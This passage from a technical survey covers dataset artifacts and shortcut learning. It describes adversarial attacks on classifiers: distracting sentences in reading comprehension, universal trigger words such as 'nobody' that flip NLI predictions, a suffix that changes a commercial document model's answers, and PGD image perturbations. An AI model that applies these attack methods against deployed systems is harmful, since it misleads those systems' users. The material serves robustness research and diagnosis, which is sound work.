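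Verma's other main measure is average precision, the mean of the precision values at each fake article when the articles are ranked from most to least suspicious. It fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475 for the simple classifier and from 1.000 to 0.871 for DistilBERT. Average precision depends on the share of fake articles, since a random ranking scores about 0.46 in the first test set and about 0.12 in the second, but Verma treats it as unaffected because it needs no threshold. AUC is safer here because it doesn't depend on the share. It also fell, so the change in share doesn't explain the whole loss.

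DistilBERT, the stronger model, lost more than the simple classifier on the new subjects. It caught almost every fake article but also flagged about 77% of the real ones. Restoring the original share of fake articles raised its F1 only to 0.689. Its average precision was below the simple classifier's in all five training runs, so the result was not a fluke of one run. On held-out validation articles from the training subjects, DistilBERT scored 0.9995, so the usual check before deployment would not have revealed the problem.

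Verma's explanation is that the training data has no fake Reuters articles and no true articles from the flagged websites, so a rule about truth and a rule about publishers would fit it equally well. A publisher's style is much easier to learn than truth, and a more capable model learns the style more precisely. The model may also have learned the subject, since every real article it trained on was about American politics and it was tested on world news.

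However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of capability, because DistilBERT's input kept the punctuation and digits that Verma removed for the simple classifiers. He argues that this difference could only have helped DistilBERT, so it can't explain the worse result. But punctuation is part of a publisher's style, and such extra cues could raise a score on familiar subjects and lower it on new ones.

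Verma trained the models on all of ISOT and tested them on LIAR, a set of 1,267 short political statements rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Every model was less accurate than labelling all the statements real, which would be correct 56.35% of the time.

This result confirms that a classifier with a high ISOT score can't necessarily judge political claims. It is weaker evidence about news from other publishers, because LIAR's statements average 18 words, while ISOT's articles average 415. Verma acknowledges that the test changes both the source and the type of text. The wording of a short claim may reveal little about whether it is true, so even a classifier without any shortcut might have scored low. A cleaner test would use true and false articles from the same publishers.

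### When benchmark accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

The fake-news models might suggest that benchmark scores say little about other data. Studies of many image models at once have often found the opposite. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, by following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. In percentage points, the new scores were close to

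$$\text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2 \quad\text{(ImageNet)}, \qquad \text{new} = 1.69 \times \text{old} - 72.7 \quad\text{(CIFAR-10)}.$$

The formula predicts a new score of 66.7% for an ImageNet model that originally scored 78.3%, and the measured score was 67.0%. Both slopes are above 1, so each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If researchers had merely tuned their models to the old test images, later models should have gained less on the new ones. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest images they had collected.

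In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models and larger changes in the data. They transformed each accuracy with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and then fitted a straight line. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the new scores that the line accounts for.

| Change from the original test | $R^2$ |
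|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a rebuilt test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to the rebuilt test set | 0.996 |
| Satellite images to later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs to new camera locations, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same images with random noise | 0.44 |

A high $R^2$ means that the new score is predictable, though it may still be much lower. It doesn't rule out shortcuts, because if all the models use the same shortcut to a similar extent, weakening the cue can lower all their scores without changing their order. Rebuilt test sets may also leave the cue intact.

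The pattern failed badly on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for breast cancer detection. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and the models were also tested on images from a hospital absent from training. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of when the line should appear. Suppose that the inputs in each of two classes are spread evenly in every direction around a class average. The new data have the same structure, but the distance between the averages is $\alpha$ times as large, the spread is $\gamma$ times as large, and the averages have also moved in a random direction. For a linear classifier with many input dimensions,

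$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}).$$

If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.7, a model with 95% accuracy falls to about 87.5% and one with 99% falls to about 95%, so the better model stays ahead. The proof requires the random direction to be unrelated to the classifier. In many dimensions, a shift in such a direction is nearly perpendicular to the classifier's weights and barely affects its output. Reversing a cue that the classifier uses moves the data directly against those weights, so the theory gives no reason to expect the line to hold when a shortcut fails.

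The relation between accuracy on the original distribution and accuracy on a new one can even be negative. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label. When they mislabelled images with a probability of 0.5 and trained until the networks fitted every label, the networks that did better on the original distribution did worse on the new one. The relation was positive when the labels were correct, and positive but weaker when training stopped before the networks had fitted all the wrong labels. For digits with misleading colours, the relation likewise changed from positive at low levels of label noise to negative at high levels.

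To fit a wrong label, a network has to use something other than the intended feature, such as accidental details of that image. Puli and colleagues' linear model, described earlier, handled misleading cues the same way. Suppose a linear classifier gives 100 irrelevant features a weight of 0.1 each and classifies an item correctly with a margin of 1. If each feature moves by 0.5 against its weight in the new data, the margin falls by 5 and the answer is wrong. With only 10 such features, the margin would fall by 0.5 and the answer would still be right. Sanyal and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear classifiers.

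In the simulations, adding training data lowered accuracy on the new distribution while raising it on the original one. At a fixed rate of labelling errors, a larger dataset contains more errors to memorise, and the classifier fit them by spreading its weight over more irrelevant features.

Their image experiments needed both wrong labels and a misleading cue to reverse the relation, but the fake-news audit suggests that a reversal may also be possible without deliberately added errors. Among the audit's simple classifiers, logistic regression scored lower than the best one on both the random split (0.981 against 0.991) and new subjects (0.700 against 0.807), as the line predicts. But DistilBERT had the highest score on the random split and by far the lowest on new subjects. So few models can't establish a trend, but in this comparison the ranking on ISOT was a poor guide to performance on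 unfamiliar subjects.

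## Fooling text classifiers with a few added words

Someone who knows that a classifier relies on a particular cue can change its prediction by adding that cue to the input. Attacks can also uncover unknown cues. A program searches for words that change a model's predictions, and a researcher then checks whether those words are artifacts in the training data. In both kinds of attack, the added words may also change the correct answer, and then the model should change its prediction.

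### Distracting sentences

In reading comprehension, a model answers a question about a paragraph by selecting a few words from it. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested models trained on SQuAD, a dataset of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They suspected that the models looked for a sentence that shared words with the question, so they added to the paragraph a sentence that used some of the same words but didn't answer the question.

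In one example, a model was given a paragraph stating that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and it correctly answered "John Elway" when asked which quarterback was 38 in that game. After the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" was added to the paragraph, the model changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

A program wrote each sentence by changing some of the question's words, inventing an answer of the right type and combining the two into a statement. Online workers corrected the grammar and rejected any sentence that conflicted with the true answer, leaving up to five sentences per question. The table shows average F1 scores, which here give partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

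| Added to the paragraph | Sixteen models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| One approved sentence, chosen at random | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| The approved sentence that did most harm | 36.4 | 79.5 |

The last row exaggerates how much the added sentences misled people, because taking the worst of several attempts counts every careless mistake. When people got a question wrong only after a sentence was added, they chose words from that sentence 27.3% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely.

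They also added ten-word strings of gibberish, each chosen to mislead one model on one question. This cut the four models' average F1 from 75.7 to 6.7, but the gibberish was much less effective against models it wasn't chosen for. Strings chosen against one model reduced its score to 4.8 and left the other three between 46 and 61. Grammatical sentences chosen against the same model reduced its score to 34.3 and the others' to between 32 and 38. This suggests that the sentences exploited a shortcut the models shared, while much of the gibberish exploited quirks of a single model.

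Training on paragraphs with added sentences raised one model's score on the attack from 34.8 to 70.4, but most of the gain disappeared when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different false answers. The retrained model then scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 for a model without the extra training. The extra training data had introduced artifacts of its own, and the model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual false answers. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) gives the same diagnosis.

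### Searching for a universal trigger

Jia and Liang needed a new sentence for each question. A universal trigger is a word or short string that pushes a model towards one prediction when added to almost any input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, defined the best trigger $t$ for a target label $\tilde y$ as the one that minimises the average loss

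$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\ell(f(t;x),\tilde y)\big],$$

where $t;x$ is the input $x$ with the trigger added. A word might change the prediction on a single input because of something unusual in that sentence. To achieve a low average loss it has to work on many inputs, so it is more likely to reveal a general rule that the model has learned.

Testing every word in the vocabulary on thousands of examples would be slow, so they used gradients to choose which words to test. A network represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. If the current trigger has embedding $e$, and $g$ is the average gradient of the loss with respect to $e$, then switching to a word with embedding $e'$ changes the loss by approximately

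$$(e'-e)\cdot g.$$

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, the current word is at (0, 0) and the gradient is (−2, 1). A word at (1, −0.5) should lower the loss by 2.5, and one at (0.5, 1) should leave it unchanged, so the first word is the better candidate. This approximation can be poor when the embeddings are far apart, so the program used it only to pick 40 candidates, then measured the actual loss for each and kept the best. It started from the word "the" and repeated these steps.

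Wallace and colleagues placed a single trigger word before the hypothesis in SNLI examples. They searched for trigger words using two networks, ESIM and the simpler DA, then tested the words on a third, DA-ELMo. The table shows accuracy with some of the best triggers.

| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.49% | 89.46% | 90.88% |
| | nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
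| | championship | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% |
| Neutral | none | 84.62% | 79.71% | 83.04% |
| | nobody | 0.53% | 8.45% | 13.61% |
| Contradiction | none | 86.31% | 84.80% | 85.17% |
| | joyously | 73.31% | 70.93% | 60.67% |

DA labelled 99.43% of the entailment items as contradictions when "nobody" was added, and 98.40% as neutral when "championship" was added. Contradictions were much harder to disrupt, and the five best triggers lowered accuracy on them by an average of 8 to 19 percentage points, depending on the network.

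The triggers worked about as well on DA-ELMo as on DA. All three networks were trained on SNLI, so they could have learned the same artifacts from it. But DA-ELMo shares most of its design with DA, so transfer between them is weaker evidence of shared artifacts than transfer between unrelated networks would be.

### From triggers to artifacts and back

To check for a link with artifacts, Wallace and colleagues ranked SNLI's words by their PMI with each label and looked up 30 triggers in the rankings. "Nobody" ranked first for contradiction, and 23 of the 30 triggers were in the top 5% for the label they produced. The exceptions included "conspicuous" and "adoptive", which were in the bottom third, so PMI doesn't explain every trigger.

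They then reversed the procedure, adding the words with the highest PMI for contradiction to entailment hypotheses. DA's accuracy fell from 89.46% to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". An attacker could have found these words by counting, without access to the network.

An attacker can also find triggers without access to the dataset. In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) generated artificial inputs by choosing words that made a trained network as confident as possible in a given label. They then searched for triggers using about 400 of these inputs instead of 9,000 real examples. The resulting words again included "nobody", which reduced ESIM's accuracy on real entailment items to 0.06%. Triggers found from artificial hypotheses alone were about as effective, and included "monkeys", "zebras" and "cats".

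An attack like this can reveal an unknown artifact. Someone who had never seen SNLI might notice the animals among the triggers and guess that mentioning something absent from the caption was a sign of contradiction. The words in the artificial inputs indicate artifacts less reliably. Their average PMI percentile for their own label was only 68 to 71, compared with the 50 expected for randomly chosen words.

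The evidence linking triggers to individual words in the training data is weaker on other datasets. On SQuAD, Wallace and colleagues searched for text that would make a model answer "new york" to any question beginning with "where". Their best trigger succeeded 46.7% of the time, compared with 16.9% for adding the answer alone and 19.9% for surrounding it with words chosen by PMI. When they reduced each question to the word "where", their trigger succeeded every time, so the model seemed to select text that resembled a place. Counting words near the answers would not have shown how strong this shortcut was.

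### What random words do

The damage done by high-PMI words is useful evidence of artifacts only if other words do less. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) seem to report in *Universal Adversarial Triggers* that other words do at least as much. Their table lists "sisters" as a random trigger that cuts accuracy on SNLI's entailment items from 91.0% to 0.6%. If an arbitrary word could do this, the success of a high-PMI word such as "nobody" would be weak evidence of artifacts.

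The researchers found "sisters" by drawing candidate words at random and then selecting among them by the model's loss. Their "random" trigger for positive film reviews, "pointless sooooo lifeless", clearly reflects this selection. If one word in a hundred were an effective trigger, a random sample of 300 would contain at least one about 95% of the time. The result for "sisters" therefore shows that a search can succeed without gradients, but it doesn't show what effect a typical word has.

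Arockiaraj and colleagues also tested hand-picked words. "Spaghetti" reduced accuracy on entailments to 19.6%, though this too was the more effective of very few options. It raised accuracy on contradictions from 79.5% to 89.7%, so it seems to have pushed the model towards that label. "Because" lowered accuracy on contradictions to 69.6% and raised it on neutral items from 88.1% to 95.7%. Both results fit how SNLI workers tended to write: they mentioned things absent from the photograph in contradictions and gave reasons in neutral hypotheses. We would not expect accuracy to rise on one label if the words had merely confused the model.

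*Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (Verma and Agarwal, 2024) uses a better control, with words drawn at random from SNLI, balanced across the three labels, without regard to their effect on the model. It compares these words with triggers found using ESIM, testing both on ELECTRA-small, a compact pretrained model similar to BERT.

| Correct label | No added word | Random words | Triggers |
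|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 90.2% | 71.2% | 25.8% |
| Neutral | 86.7% | 84.0% | 25.8% |
| Contradiction | 91.1% | 91.6% | 83.6% |

On entailments, random words caused a drop of 19 percentage points, about 30% as large as the drop caused by triggers. On neutral items, the drop from random words was less than 5% as large as the drop from triggers. Most of the drop therefore depends on which word the attacker adds, as the artifact explanation predicts, but an estimate of the effect of "nobody" should subtract the effect of adding any word.

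### Whether the added word changes the correct label

When random words were added, most of ELECTRA's new errors on entailments were "neutral" answers. Some of these answers may be correct, because a hypothesis that follows from the premise may no longer do so once it contains a word the premise doesn't support. However, a single word in front of a complete sentence often has no clear meaning.

Jia and Liang tested for this problem by having people answer the altered questions. They also inspected 100 of one model's failures and found only one where the added sentence could count as answering the question. For sentiment, Wallace and colleagues banned opinion words from their triggers, and "zoning tapping fiennes" still lowered accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Arockiaraj and colleagues allowed such words, and triggers such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage" lowered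 accuracy to as little as 4%. But a reader could reasonably call a review that opens with those words negative, so the lower figure isn't evidence of a worse flaw in the model.

Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, examined the problem in fact checking, where a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Many of the best triggers were negations such as "nothing" and "nobody". Adding one to a supported claim can make it false, so "refuted" becomes the right answer. They therefore added a second objective, which used another neural network to favour triggers that kept the claim's meaning close to the original.

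Without this objective, the ten best triggers for turning "supported" into "refuted" reduced the model's average F1 on supported claims from 0.938 to 0.060. Adding the objective raised the average to 0.702. The most effective trigger was still "never", with an F1 of 0.048, so the second network had failed to exclude an obvious change of meaning. The other nine triggers averaged about 0.77, so the model's weakness was much smaller than the first result suggested.

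Atanasova and colleagues argue that triggers in NLI have the same fault. Wallace and colleagues compared the SNLI predictions with the original labels, so their figures don't show whether a prediction changed because of a shortcut or because the trigger changed the meaning. The neutral items help to separate the two. If "nobody" negated the hypothesis, entailments would become contradictions, but neutral items would stay neutral, because a premise that leaves a statement open also leaves its denial open. Yet DA labelled 91.54% of the neutral items as contradictions when "nobody" was added. This is hard to defend unless "nobody" means that no one is present, which would contradict any caption that mentions a person.

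Adding "joyously" has a far smaller effect than adding "nobody" but gives better evidence of a shortcut. The word adds a detail, and a false statement with an extra detail is still false, so contradictions should remain contradictions. With "joyously" added, DA labelled 29.04% of them neutral, up from 10.10%. Researchers could find out how much of the "nobody" effect is error by asking people to label a sample of the altered pairs.

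### Why contradictions resist

Wallace and colleagues suggested that word overlap makes contradictions harder to attack. Models tend to predict entailment when the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, the shortcut that HANS tests. A universal trigger is the same for every premise, so it can't reliably increase the overlap. This may explain why triggers rarely turn other predictions into entailment, but not why it is also hard to turn contradiction predictions into neutral ones.

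The triggers lowered ELECTRA's accuracy on contradictions by only 7.4 percentage points. Verma and Agarwal proposed that contradictions contain more giveaway words, which still indicate the correct label after the attacker adds a trigger. They counted 312 occurrences of the five words most strongly correlated with contradiction, compared with 128 for neutral and 57 for entailment.

The explanation is plausible, but those counts are weak evidence for it. SNLI has about 190,000 contradictions, so if the counts cover the whole dataset, these five words appear in fewer than 0.2% of them. Most of the protection would have to come from many weaker cues. A direct test would compare how much triggers reduce accuracy on contradictions that contain giveaway words and on those that don't.

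Correct reasoning may also explain part of the resistance, because adding a detail to a contradiction does not usually make it true or uncertain. The effects of random words fit this explanation, since they reduced accuracy most on entailments, a little on neutral items and not at all on contradictions. If so, resistance to triggers doesn't show that a model handles contradictions without shortcuts. A model that recognised contradictions only by words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" would also be hard to fool by adding words, because the original cue would still be there.

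### A recent result

The SNLI results come from small or older networks, but universal triggers also work on at least one current commercial model that answers fixed questions about documents. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) reports that a single short suffix per dataset changed the model's answer on 43% of unseen documents, while a neutral note changed none. This shows that the model is brittle, but linking a suffix to a dataset artifact would require access to the training data or further tests of which cues the model uses.

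## Imperceptible image perturbations and the features they exploit

Unlike the triggers that fool text classifiers, which are words anyone can read, the changes that fool an image classifier can be too small to notice. An attacker can adjust every pixel so slightly that a cat looks the same to a person, but the predicted label changes to "dog". Many researchers put this down to faults in the networks, such as overfitting. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the perturbations often work by changing patterns that do predict the label but that people can't see. If so, an image dataset could contain artifacts that people couldn't find by looking at the pictures.

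### How an attacker finds a perturbation

An image from CIFAR-10 is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, three for each of its 32 by 32 pixels. The attacker chooses how to measure the size of a change to the image and sets a limit $\varepsilon$ on that size. Two common measures are the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) and the largest change to any single number. With a Euclidean limit of 0.5, the typical change to each number is about 0.009, or a little over two steps on the usual 0–255 scale.

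The standard attack, projected gradient descent, starts from the original image and takes repeated steps towards a target class $t$:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_k - \alpha\,\nabla_x \ell(f(x_k), t)\big).$$

The gradient gives the direction of pixel change that lowers the loss for the target class fastest, $\alpha$ sets the step length, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ brings the image back within the limit if the step goes too far.

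### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho.$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if it still predicts the label after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image:

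$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted perturbations. A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second condition for every $\gamma \ge 0$. People choose $\Delta$ to match what they consider a small change, so the same feature can be robust under one choice and non-robust under another.

Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and an input consists of 400 independent, normally distributed numbers, each with mean $0.1y$ and standard deviation 1. The sign of any one number gives the right label about 54% of the time. Their sum has mean $40y$ and standard deviation 20, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time. Shifting each number by 0.2 against the label, a fifth of its standard deviation, changes the mean of the sum to $-40y$ and reduces accuracy to 2.3%.

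Shifts of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel, moving the sum by about 4 instead of 80. Accuracy would barely change, at 97.5%. A classifier can therefore handle random noise well and still fail when someone chooses the changes.

To apply the definitions, we divide the sum by its root mean square, $\sqrt{40^2+20^2} \approx 44.7$. The normalized sum has a usefulness of $40/44.7 \approx 0.89$. The attack subtracts $0.2 \times 400/44.7 \approx 1.79$, which leaves −0.89. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) built a feature on the same principle from real pictures of trucks and frogs by combining many patterns that were each too weak to be much use.

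### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training replaces the ordinary loss with the loss after the worst permitted change:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} \ell(f(x+\delta), y)\Big].$$

The program attacks each training image, keeps the correct label and updates the network on the attacked version. Ilyas and colleagues used seven attack steps per image, so each update needed roughly eight gradient computations instead of one.

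The method also tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images. Adding one strong number to the example, with mean $y$ and standard deviation 0.5, helps show why. Used alone, this number predicts $y$ correctly as often as the sum of the 400 weak ones does.

| Classifier uses | Normal accuracy | Accuracy when every number shifts by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The 400 weak numbers | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| The strong number | 97.7% | 94.5% |
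| The best weighted sum of all 401 | 99.8% | 39% |

Ordinary training favours the weighted sum because the weak numbers contain extra information. Under attack, each weak number points to the wrong label on average, so the best classifier under adversarial training ignores them all. Ignoring them lowers normal accuracy by about two percentage points and raises accuracy under attack by 55 points.

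Normal accuracy fell more on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments lowered it from 95.3% to 90.8% and raised accuracy under attacks of size 0.5 from 0% to 70.9%. They also describe a case where one classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust but ordinary training doesn't find it, so robustness doesn't always require lower accuracy.

Adversarial training protects less against larger perturbations. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) adversarially trained a network that classified 87.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 61.6% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, to 14.2% at 16/255 and to 1.4% at 32/255.

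### Removing non-robust features from the data

If non-robust features in the data cause the weakness, removing them should make ordinary training produce a more robust network. Ilyas and colleagues couldn't list these features, so they used an adversarially trained network to filter them out.

1. Train a robust network on CIFAR-10 by adversarial training.
2. Take a training image $x$ with label $y$, and choose another training image at random as a starting point.
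3. Adjust the starting image's pixels by gradient descent until the robust network's last internal layer responds to it almost as it does to $x$.
4. Give the result the label $y$, and repeat for every training image.
5. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way, and test it on normal and attacked images.

The new images should contain the features that the robust network uses. Other patterns left over from the starting image were there before the label was assigned, so they shouldn't predict it. A second dataset, made with an ordinary network as the filter, served as a control.

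| Training | Normal images | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original data | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, data filtered by an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, data filtered by a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, original data | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

The control shows that the filtering procedure doesn't produce robustness by itself. Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5% to 48.2%, so the data influence how vulnerable a network becomes. But the filtered data provided much less than the full benefit of adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with a much stronger attack, which could change each number in an image by up to 8/255, giving a Euclidean length of about 1.7 if every number changed by that much. Under this attack, a network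 trained on the filtered data scored 2.0%, against 61.6% with adversarial training.

### Training on labels that look wrong

The second experiment tests whether non-robust features alone can teach a network to classify normal images.

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, choose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that replaces each class with the next one on the list.
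3. Perturb the image by at most 0.5 so that the network predicts the target class.
4. Label the perturbed image with the target class.
5. Train a new network on these images and labels, and test it on normal images with their correct labels.

Almost all the labels in the random-target set look wrong to a person, as do all the labels in the fixed-target set. The new networks still scored 63.3% with random targets and 43.7% with fixed ones, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained information about what the target classes normally look like to a network.

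The fixed-target result is the more surprising of the two. If the rule relabels every cat in the training set as a dog, a network that learned from the visible animal would label normal cats as dogs and score close to zero. Ilyas and colleagues' network gave the shifted label for only 16.2% of normal test images, so it had relied more on the invisible patterns than on the visible ones. When they built the perturbations with a robust network instead, the result reversed, with 5.8% of labels correct and 65.5% shifted.

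On a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine classes, the scores were 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with fixed ones. These scores are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 original ImageNet categories in the subset are dogs. If dogs make up the same proportion of the test images, always answering "dog" would score 58%.

The theory also suggests that a perturbation designed for one network often fools others because networks trained on the same kind of data tend to learn the same non-robust features. Of the five network designs tested, the ones that learned most from the relabelled images were also the easiest to fool with perturbations made for the original network, which is consistent with this explanation.

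### Perturbations that teach nothing

The online journal *Distill* published several responses in August 2019. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also find perturbations that contain no useful feature. The attack pushes one network $f$ towards the target class while keeping ten separately trained networks $f_i$ on the correct one, by minimising

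$$\ell(f(x), t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\ell(f_i(x), y).$$

The second term discourages perturbations that change a feature all the networks use, because these would also mislead the other ten. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of perturbation. The last two columns are for a new network trained on the relabelled images and tested on normal ones.

| Attack and measure of size | Fools a freshly trained network | Correct label | Shifted label |
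|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, Euclidean | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Standard, largest change | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, largest change | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

All four attacks fooled the network they targeted at least 98% of the time. Nakkiran's perturbations fooled almost no other network, and a new network trained on the perturbed images learned from the visible objects.

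The standard attacks also gave weaker results than in the original experiment. With the largest-change measure, the new network classified images by the visible object more often than by the invisible pattern. It still learned something from non-robust features, since 23.7% is well above chance, but whether a network relies more on them than on visible features seems to depend on the details of the attack.

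Nakkiran's other example has no non-robust features in the data. The task is to distinguish all-black from all-white images with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule based on brightness withstands very large perturbations. When a network was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, its predictions changed on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01, but a network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. The first network became fragile by memorising the wrong labels, much as the linear models described earlier used noise to fit their exceptions.

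Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), the original team, replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had never meant to claim that every adversarial perturbation uses a real feature, or that the dataset is the only cause. Their claim was that fixing faults in networks won't remove the problem while useful non-robust features remain. They added that Nakkiran's perturbations did not transfer between networks and that networks trained on them did not learn useful features, as their account of transfer predicts. The reply is convincing, but it means that anyone auditing a dataset cannot treat the existence of a perturbation as evidence of a pattern in the data.

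### Leaked features and copied features

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, questioned the random-target result for a different reason. Suppose a visible feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by 0.1. With random targets, half of the images labelled "cat" start at 1 and half at −1, so the attack moves their average from 0 to 0.1. It moves the average for images labelled "dog" to −0.1. A network could learn the visible feature from this weak correlation. With fixed targets, the images labelled "cat" are dogs with a value of −0.9, so the visible feature still indicates a dog.

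To measure the leakage, Goh trained a linear classifier on the relabelled images using only ten provably robust features. It scored 23.5% on normal images when the training targets were random and 6.8% when they were fixed. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total matches Ilyas and colleagues' result on the ImageNet subset. Their CIFAR-10 result was 63.3%, so leakage could account for a larger share than Goh's comparison suggests. A more flexible classifier might also extract more. The fixed-target result is therefore the better evidence for useful non-robust features.

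In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), Eric Wallace argued that the second network was in effect copying the first, which had been trained on correct labels and used to generate every perturbation. Engstrom and colleagues largely accepted this description, but replied that the second network can't be copying the first one's parameters, because the experiment also works when the two have different architectures. They concluded that it must be copying features, which would not help on normal images unless they predicted the labels there.

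In a comment, Goh identified a problem with the definition of useful, non-robust features. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, although the fragile part predicts nothing. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, but pointed out that such mixtures can't explain the fixed-target result, because the attack would change only the useless part and the network would learn to associate the useful part with the wrong label.

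### Separating the two kinds of perturbation

In January 2026, Crawford and colleagues devised a way to measure Nakkiran's distinction. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and averaged their predicted probabilities. For each successful attack, they measured how far the perturbation moved this average and divided by the typical distance between normal images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the perturbation changes the average prediction about as much as replacing the image with one from the target class would. A score near 0 means that the perturbation exploits a fault specific to the attacked network, which they call an adversarial bug.

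| Largest change per number | Attacked network's accuracy | Successful attacks scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Most of the smallest successful perturbations were bugs, while nearly all of those at 8/255 changed features that the copies shared. The cut-off of 0.1 is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues expect a continuum between the two kinds of perturbation.

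Bugs were also unstable when the researchers applied small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes to the attacked images. Ordinary perturbations still produced the target class 95.1% of the time. Perturbations made by Nakkiran's method did so only 3.9% of the time, and the network returned to the correct class 85.7% of the time. This check is easy to run, but it suits only networks trained with similar random changes.

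The two weaknesses also respond to different treatments. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network so that small changes to its parameters don't raise the loss much, cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average Euclidean perturbation needed to change the shared features stayed at 0.38, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61. This supports the original team's claim that fixing bugs doesn't fix the other weakness.

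The measurement also helps explain why the filtered dataset gave limited protection. At 8/255, fewer than 10% of successful attacks on the network trained on this dataset scored below 0.1, so most had changed shared features. The network had apparently learned non-robust features even from images meant to exclude them.

### Whether a non-robust feature is an artifact

A feature can be imperceptible to people and still be relevant to the task. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggested that many non-robust features respond to small fragments of things people do see, such as the texture of a dog's nose, rather than to unrelated quirks of the dataset. They trained networks on relabelled images, where only non-robust features should help, and tested them on images filtered through a robust network, where only robust features should help. If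 the two kinds of feature were unrelated, accuracy should not exceed chance.

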